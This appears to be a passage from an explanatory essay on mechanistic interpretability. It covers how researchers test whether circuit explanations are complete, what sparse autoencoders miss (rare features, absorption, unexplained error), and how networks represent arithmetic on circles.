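The criteria above test which components belong to an explanation, but not whether the explanation is right about what each component represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that tests both. Researchers identify every change to the network's activations that should not hurt performance if the explanation is right, make as many of them as possible at once, and measure how much performance drops.

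Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers as input. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D outputs yes if either check succeeds. A fourth component, C, is hypothesized not to affect the output.

If the hypothesis is right, then for the input (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace B's activation with its activation on any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's with its activation on any input at all. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. It takes each activation it needs from an input chosen at random from all those that should be equivalent at that point.

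This procedure can reveal an omission that nobody has thought of. Suppose the network also answers yes when the third number is greater than 3, and uses C to check this. For the input (1, 2, 7) it should answer yes. Under the hypothesis, C doesn't matter, so the procedure may give C its activation from (5, 6, 2), and the network then answers no. Over many inputs these errors lower the network's performance, which shows the experimenter that the hypothesis is incomplete.

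The more specific the hypothesis, the more severe the test. "The whole network somehow computes the answer" passes perfectly because it permits no replacement that could do any damage. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis like this and making it more specific while watching the score. One application tested a hypothesis about a small network that judges whether brackets are balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and a third head checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. This hypothesis permits a great many replacements, so passing the test is much stronger evidence for it.

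Even then, the method tests only which inputs a component treats alike. The hypothesis that A represents "greater than 3" permits exactly the same replacements as the hypothesis that it represents "3 or less". Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Explanations made of attention heads are coarse, because one head may do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that builds explanations out of latents instead. The latents come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE learns to rebuild an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an MLP from the MLP's input. The MLP is the block of neurons in each layer that processes every position in the text separately.

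The simplest test of completeness is to replace all the MLPs with their transcoded versions and see whether the network still works. In an 18-layer language model, the modified network gave the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also build up from one layer to the next.

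To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by adding back what each transcoder got wrong on that prompt as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns, which determine the positions from which each head takes information, at their values in the original network. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence of completeness, because the error nodes supply whatever the latents fail to explain. An attribution graph shows how strongly the words of the prompt, the latents and the error nodes influence one another and the output, so researchers can measure how much of the influence on the output comes from the error nodes.

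Anthropic uses two scores to measure how complete an explanation is. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

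An invented graph shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from one latent and 20% from an error node. Half of the latent's input comes from the words of the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 40%, because 40% of the influence on the output traces back to the words through the latent. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That share is 80% for the output node, which has a weight of 1, and 50% for the latent, which has a weight of 0.8, so the score is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or about 67%. The completeness score is higher because it counts a step that the graph explains well even if an earlier step is unexplained, while the replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the words.

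A graph could get 100% on both scores and still leave out something important. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it. One prompt contains the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, N, which the model has to complete. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, "DAG", but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend. If so, no error node represents the omission, and it lowers neither score.

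The full graphs are also too large to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. With the default settings, this leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, the researchers change particular latents and check whether the original network responds as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

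### Loss recovered

Researchers often summarise how much of a network's performance an SAE preserves with a number called loss recovered. Loss is a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The calculation uses the loss of the intact network, the loss when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the original activation, and the loss when the activation is ablated:

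loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact network, 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation, and 10.0 when that activation is ablated. The SAE then recovers (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the loss increase caused by ablation, but this does not necessarily mean that only 2.5% of what the network does is missing.

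The loss-recovered figure depends largely on how the researcher ablates the layer. Setting a whole layer's activation to zero can severely damage a network's predictions. At a loss of 10.0, the network typically gives the correct next word a probability of about one in 22,000, so almost any replacement would do better. If the researcher had instead replaced the activation with its average over many texts and got a loss of 3.0, the same SAE would have recovered only 0.8 of the 1.0 increase in loss, or 80%. A loss-recovered figure therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the three losses used to calculate it.

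The rise from 2.0 to 2.2 also matters, because it means the probability the network gives to the correct word typically falls by about 18%. The intact network may have needed a great deal of extra training to get from 2.2 down to 2.0. If so, the SAE has lost some of the network's most sophisticated abilities while keeping the easy ones.

Missing a rare feature hardly changes the loss recovered. If an SAE misses a feature that matters for one word in 10,000, and this adds 5 to the loss on that word (a very large error), the average loss rises by 0.0005. In the first calculation, loss recovered would fall from 97.5% to 97.494%.

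### Different explanations that pass the same test

Passing every test that researchers can devise doesn't prove an explanation right, because a very different explanation may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

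The researchers first looked for circuits by running each possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 altogether.

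Méloux and colleagues next worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tried two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons, including matches for both. In every match, changing a value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output.

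Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion should eliminate some of the 85 circuits, since a circuit that omits a working duplicate will fail it. It doesn't help choose between interpretations, because it tests which parts belong to the circuit, not what they compute. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not identify a unique explanation in their experiments either, and they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

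Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the problem may be milder for them than the XOR network suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show that it does.

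Different explanations can pass the same tests, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants to predict or control the network's behaviour on familiar inputs, any explanation that reliably does so is enough, and Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what the network will do on new inputs, where explanations that agreed on every test may give different predictions.

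To say that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most papers allow only linear rules, which in effect read each variable from a direction in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that the underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require linear rules. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

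Roughly, this is because a sufficiently complicated rule can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation, the rule can identify the input from the activation and then calculate the value the algorithm should have. The match then comes from the rule's own calculation, so we learn very little about the network from it.

An unrestricted rule would appear to find a given feature in any network. Requiring linear rules avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store features as directions, which a complete account would have to establish. If a network stores some feature in an unknown format, a linear rule may miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a rule to allow without assuming something about how networks encode information.

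### The behaviour, the inputs and the ablation

Every test of completeness, except a formal proof that covers every input, requires the experimenter to choose a behaviour to explain. Wang and colleagues chose the gap between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John", which doesn't depend on how the network predicts that a name should come next. They deliberately excluded that prediction by ablating heads in a way that preserved the grammar of the sentence. They also left all the MLPs in place, although the network can't do the task without them. Their circuit could therefore be complete only as an account of how attention heads determine which of the two names scores higher.

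An average score can also hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that scored 7 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest would average 3.5, almost the same as the model's 3.56, but behave quite differently. Some behaviours are also much easier to reproduce than others. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the head of the model's output distribution, which is the set of words with the highest probabilities. A test limited to those words could give this small part a high score even if it got the rest of the distribution wrong.

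The choice of inputs matters as much. Wang and colleagues used sentences built from 15 templates, then wrote new ones in which both names occurred twice, for example by adding a remark about Mary's good day before the sentence in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on the new sentences, compared with 0.7% on the originals. Their circuit had helped them predict that the model would struggle, which is evidence for the circuit. But some of the circuit's heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that had never arisen in the original sentences and that their analysis did not cover.

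*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of dependence by finding circuits on one version of the task and testing them on others. One circuit, limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on the two-name sentences used to find it. Its score fell to −0.41 on sentences with filler added and to −0.62 on sentences with three names. The circuit was poor even on the original sentences, so the drop can't show how a good one would fare. A circuit found on the sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-name sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

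Experimenters also have to choose whether to replace an ablated activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Redwood Research prefers the last option, called resampling, because zero and the average may put the network into a state it never enters in normal use.

Whether a test detects a missing component can depend on how it replaces the outputs of components outside the proposed circuit. Suppose two components each output 1 for French text and 0 for English, and the network answers in French if either output is 1. A researcher proposes a circuit with only one of them. If the test sets the other's output to zero, the circuit still works perfectly, and the test misses the omission. If the test instead uses that component's output on a randomly chosen text, and half the texts are French, the replacement will be 1 for about half of the English texts. The network will then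 answer those in French, and the researcher will know that the circuit is incomplete.

Resampling doesn't help test a component that is inactive on every test input. Its output is always zero, so zero, mean and resampling ablation all replace it with zero and leave the network's behavior unchanged.

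## How much do current methods leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to reconstruct part of an activation, lack a latent for information the model clearly has, or have a latent that stays inactive when it should be active. Researchers have measured all three kinds of omission in large language models, and the results vary enormously with the measure used. For one SAE trained on GPT-4, the loss is under 2% by one reasonable measure and 90% by another.

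### Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known attempt to list the features of a large commercial model dates from May 2024, when Anthropic applied SAEs to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or part of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

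Variance explained measures how much smaller an SAE's squared error is than the error from guessing the average activation every time. That guess explains none of the variance, and a perfect reconstruction explains all of it. At 65%, the SAE's squared error is 35% of the guess's. That 35% isn't the share of features the SAE missed, because a feature accounts for a lot of variance if its arrow is long or it appears often, even if the model hardly relies on it.

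Many latents in Templeton and colleagues' larger SAEs were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. This was probably a failure of training, not a sign that the model had no more features to find. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used better training methods to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of the latents were dead.

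### London boroughs and coffee shops

Templeton and colleagues also started from a list of things the model knew and checked whether the SAE had a latent for each. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model explained what activated each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have barely counted.

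Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest SAE. The test may undercount slightly, since it would miss a borough's latent if it was only the sixth most active. The model might also have no separate feature for some boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

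Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents.

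| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Working latents | Frequency that gives a concept roughly an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

If the pattern continues, finding a latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training text needed to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and the computation is proportional to the product of the two. Training a hundred times as many latents would therefore take ten thousand times as much computation. They had no estimate of how many features there are, but they think they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all, and that finding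 the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training text or in the model's for the SAE to find it. If only the SAE's text matters, a researcher who wants latents for London boroughs can train an SAE on a lot of writing about London. If the model's text matters too, the model may store rare concepts in a way that makes them harder to find, whatever the SAE is trained on.

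Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave a similar warning about the same work in *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's informal notes. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He added that networks may also have many features that each store one memorised passage. He compared these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its influence, and warned that it may be "effectively impossible" to find features rarer than some level.

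Olah also said that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features may follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item appears a thousandth as often as the most common. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 1.2 billion features that follow this law exactly, and a dictionary contains the 12 million most common. That 1% of the features would account for about 79% of the times any feature is active, and the missing 99% would account for the other 21%. Such a dictionary would look quite good on average, but the model would still constantly use features missing from it, even though each one would rarely be active.

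### GPT-4 with a tenth of its training

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expressed what an SAE loses in terms of training compute. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. It predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, which compares using the SAE's reconstructions with setting the layer to zero. Both figures can be right because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much that a rise equivalent to removing most of the training compute looks small beside it.

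The 10% figure doesn't show that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features, because one omission that slightly affected every word could raise the loss as much as millions of omissions that each affected a few words. But OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the work, that mapping all the concepts in the most advanced models might take billions or trillions of latents.

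A bigger dictionary may not be enough. When Gao and colleagues fitted formulas for how an SAE's error falls as it grows, the fit was much better if they included an error that no number of latents would remove. For GPT-4, with n latents in the dictionary and k active at once, their formula for the unexplained share of the variance is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

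The first term falls as the number of latents, n, rises, and the second doesn't depend on n. For 16 million latents, with 32 active at once, the terms come to 0.10 and 0.20, so 30% of the variance is unexplained. With a thousand times as many latents, the formula still gives 23% unexplained, though that is a long way to extrapolate. Raising the number active at once from 32 to 128 lowers the second term only from 0.20 to 0.18.

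Gao and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that activations may contain noise or structure other than sparse features. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

### What the error contains

By examining what an SAE fails to reconstruct, researchers might learn whether it consists of ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would catch. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried this on models from Google and Meta in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used "dark matter" for everything missing from the reconstruction, whereas Olah meant only rare features.

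The study measured how well a linear rule could predict the SAE's error from the activation. Suppose a layer has three perpendicular features and the dictionary has only the first two. The activation (1, 1, 1) leaves an error of (0, 0, 1), and (1, 0, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2). The linear rule "keep the third number and set the others to zero" gives the error every time. A missing feature therefore tends to produce an error that a linear rule can predict. Now suppose the dictionary has all three features, but the SAE fails to detect the third whenever its value is below 0.5. The error then equals the third number when that number is below 0.5 and is zero otherwise, which no linear rule can reproduce.

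Depending on the SAE, the best linear rule predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A linear rule also usually predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size from token to token. Larger SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues think that the linear part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet and that the nonlinear part is mostly something else. Their best evidence comes from comparing SAEs that had larger and larger dictionaries but about the same number of active latents. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as it should if the larger ones were picking up missing features. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they studied and fell a little in some other layers.

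They then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. Putting the nonlinear part back improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it was not harmless noise.

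More latents should reduce the linear error, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants a complete list of features. The nonlinear error is harder to interpret. It could come from information that the model stores in an unknown format, or from mistakes the SAE makes with ordinary features, such as overlooking small values. Engels and colleagues tested the second possibility by keeping the dictionary and using a slower, more careful procedure to choose which latents should be active. This reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the main cause, though the dictionary could be. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how features that occupy several dimensions would affect the way the error falls as dictionaries grow.

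### Latents that miss what they seem to track

An SAE can have a latent for a feature and reconstruct the activation perfectly, yet that latent can still fail to activate when the feature is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one feature never appears without another, as with the word "short" and the property of starting with S.

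If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), then the word "short" has the activation (1, 1), and other words starting with S have (1, 0). An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents to reconstruct "short", for a penalty of 2λ. But if its second latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, that latent can reconstruct "short" alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty for the blue square fell by the same amount, but only when the SAE had a third latent available. Here two latents are enough, because (0, 1) never occurs by itself and the SAE doesn't need to represent it. The first latent is then active on every word that starts with S except "short".

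Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside a second, the SAE's latent for the second feature stopped activating whenever the first was active.

Researchers found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent seemed to track words that start with S, and it was active on every S word in their example except "short", which activated its own latent instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the first-letter direction as the "starts with S" latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. When the researchers ablated the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first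 letter. Ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the part that lay along the first-letter direction. Someone monitoring only the "starts with S" latent would therefore have missed that the model was using the first-letter feature on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active latents did not eliminate it. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples identified first letters better than any SAE latent, but researchers can train such a classifier only if they already know what to look for.

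Absorption is a serious problem for safety because the missing cases can be arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with S and inactive on the rest for no obvious reason. A latent for deception might similarly be inactive on one particular kind of fraud because a more specific latent had absorbed it. Variance explained and loss recovered would not reveal this gap, since the reconstruction would still be accurate. Absorption was still a concern in 2026, when *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compared SAE designs by how much absorption they show and extended the test from first letters to families of related concepts.

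For most latents, nobody has a list of the words that should activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) instead gave a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages also activated the latent. In a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested were highly interpretable by an automatic score. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

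The low scores don't seem to come from badly written passages. People compared passages that failed to activate a latent with ones that had activated it, and rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine examples.

About 6% of these apparently clear latents miss at least half of what they seem to track. This figure covers only the easier cases. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped responding when their examples were shortened. These rules excluded 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size. The average also got worse as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, but their latents are, on average, less reliable signs of whether a concept is present.

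### Can anyone count what they haven't seen?

Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed from the number they found only once or twice, using formulas developed by statisticians. The same formulas work for latents. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 10 million tokens and records the most active latent for each token, and that 50,000 latents appear exactly once in the record and 20,000 exactly twice.

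The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be something new. Imagine removing one observation from the record and checking whether its latent appears anywhere in the rest. It doesn't if the latent appeared only once, which is true of 50,000 observations out of 10 million. The estimated chance that the next token's most active latent will be a new one is therefore

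50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

Hundreds of latents may be active on a real token. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) shows that the same formula works when each observation can reveal several things. If the invented counts covered every active latent instead of just the strongest, the researcher should expect 0.005 new latents per token, or about one every 200 tokens.

A second formula, Chao1, estimates how many latents the researcher hasn't seen. It squares the number seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice:

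50,000² / (2 × 20,000) = 62,500

To see why this works, suppose that about 139,000 latents are equally rare and each appears 0.8 times on average in a record of this length. Probability theory predicts that about 50,000 will appear once and 20,000 twice, as in the record, and that 62,500 will not appear at all. In reality, some latents are much rarer than others, so the formula gives too low a number, and statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a minimum.

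This estimate of the number of unseen latents can be far too low. If the example also included a billion latents that were each the most active on only one token in 10 trillion, about 1,000 of them would appear in the record, once each. The number of latents seen once would rise to 51,000, and the estimate of the unseen would rise from 62,500 to about 65,000, when the true number would be over a billion. If Olah is right about rare features, researchers are in roughly this situation.

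Chance adds error too, mostly in small samples. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, a teaching page from the University of Pennsylvania, draws 100 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000 and uses Good–Turing to estimate how many different numbers there are. Five attempts gave estimates from 575 to 2,450. Lee and Boehme's *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* describes a way to find estimators whose average squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, but this still doesn't make it possible to count very rare things.

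Better statistics also can't help with features that have no latent. Suppose the researcher's dictionary has a million latents and 900,000 have appeared in the record. By the Chao1 estimate, at least 62,500 of the other 100,000 are probably rare, not dead. This is useful to know because Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead after it had been inactive for 10 million tokens, and a rare latent could be inactive that long. But if the model has a feature for a London borough and the dictionary has no latent for it, that feature can't appear in the record even once, however often the text mentions the borough, and the estimate of 62,500 doesn't include it.

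Researchers could try to get around this limit by pooling latents from many SAEs and counting matching ones once. But as with the fish estimate, the count would mean little unless the units stayed the same from one SAE to the next. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest, and researchers would count each of these as a discovery. Even good SAEs may not agree, since according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), good functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible.

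Researchers could easily test how far off such estimates are with Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations, which came from 3,200 known features. In the realistic version, the SAEs missed most of these features. Researchers could apply Chao1 to a pool of SAEs trained on that data and compare the estimate with 3,200. An accurate estimate would still leave doubt about real models, but an inaccurate one would be a strong reason not to trust the method on them.

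For now, the borough test is a better guide to what SAEs miss, because the list of boroughs came from outside the SAE. The test revealed missing latents that counting the existing ones could not have shown. Researchers can repeat it for other subjects, such as diseases or programming errors, if they have a good list and evidence that the model knows the items on it, but they can't list concepts that nobody has thought of.

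## Have whole kinds of feature been missed before?

Every estimate of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has missed assumes that the network stores the missing features the same way as those already found. Interpretability researchers have had to give up such assumptions several times. The field's history is short, but it is more direct evidence about unknown ways of storing features than the history of microscopes is.

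### From neurons to directions

In some of the earliest work on circuits, researchers found features in an image model that detect lines, which later layers combined into curve detectors. Anyone who treated single neurons as the features would miss a feature spread across many neurons. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, revealed this problem.

Researchers turned to directions, which they had been finding in word representations since at least 2013, and many adopted the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this hypothesis into two claims: everything a language model represents lies along one-dimensional lines, and each activation is a sum of a few of these representations. An ordinary SAE is built on both assumptions.

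### Adding on a circle

A network that does simple arithmetic can use features very different from anything a person would think to look for. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2.

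The network treats each number as an angle, and the 12-hour clock is enough to show how this works. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 8 they are (−0.5, −0.87), and for 6 they are (−1, 0). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

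cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Going past the top of the circle automatically subtracts 12 from 14, so no separate step is needed.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which each hour spans 150 degrees, widens the gap. The correct answer then totals 2, and no other hour totals more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles.

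Each neuron's activity rose and fell in a wave as the input numbers increased. Someone looking for a neuron that stood for the number 8 would not have found one. For one neuron, the wave repeated about every 2.7 numbers, so a list of the inputs that activated it most would have looked random.

Nanda and colleagues noticed these waves throughout the network and analysed them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Removing the five frequencies that the network relied on reduced it to guessing, while removing the rest slightly improved its performance. There are only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check an explanation of this network on all of them, which nobody can do for a language model.

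The Fourier transform suits addition on a clock particularly well, though *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it elegant but specific to that task. Networks also learn to multiply and take the remainder. When researchers applied the Fourier transform to these networks, they found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used some less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to the transform, which doesn't fit multiplication.

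When divided by 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. In this arithmetic, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5.) If a network places the numbers round a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, it can multiply by adding angles. A researcher who expects them in the order 1 to 6 will see a jumble. The paper uses a transform designed for multiplication and finds a few clear frequencies and an algorithm much like the one for addition.

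A format found in one network may be absent from another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task.

### The days of the week

Engels and colleagues looked for features with more than one dimension in language models without special training in arithmetic. They reasoned that an SAE would represent a circle in pieces, using many latents that pointed in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the results. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found three in which the points formed a circle in the right order, one each for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century.

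To test whether models use such circles, the researchers asked two larger open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". They found the plane in which the seven days form a circle and moved Monday's point to another day's position. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of Monday remained. If the model uses the circle, moving the point to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this edit shifted the models' preferences among answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day.

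In Mistral, a circle taken from the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled examples. It worked much better when the researchers reused it two layers earlier. This is good evidence for the SAE, which had found the pieces of a feature it could not represent as a single latent.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A model therefore needs more than a circle to do the calculation.

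Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few features of this kind. There might not be many, most might have more than two dimensions, or their grouping method might miss them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* supports the last possibility, since it finds that similar directions are not always enough to identify the pieces of a curved feature. The paper groups latents by whether they tend to be active together or separately, and reports recovering known shapes and new ones.

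### Second thoughts about the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Researchers already knew that models arrange months in a circle, so it had been natural to suppose that models would instead add months by moving round it, as the small network does with numbers.

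They showed this by copying part of an activation from one kind of question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114. Even when the model got a month wrong, copying often showed that it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it into a month.

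The model represents these sums with circles, but the circles' sizes come from ordinary decimal numbers. On a circle of ten, for example, 14 is in the same place as 4. Just 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Someone who looked only for a circle of twelve at that stage of the calculation would have missed the mechanism.

This is compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the model's representation of the day or month in the question. The circle can represent that day or month even if the model does the addition elsewhere in another format.

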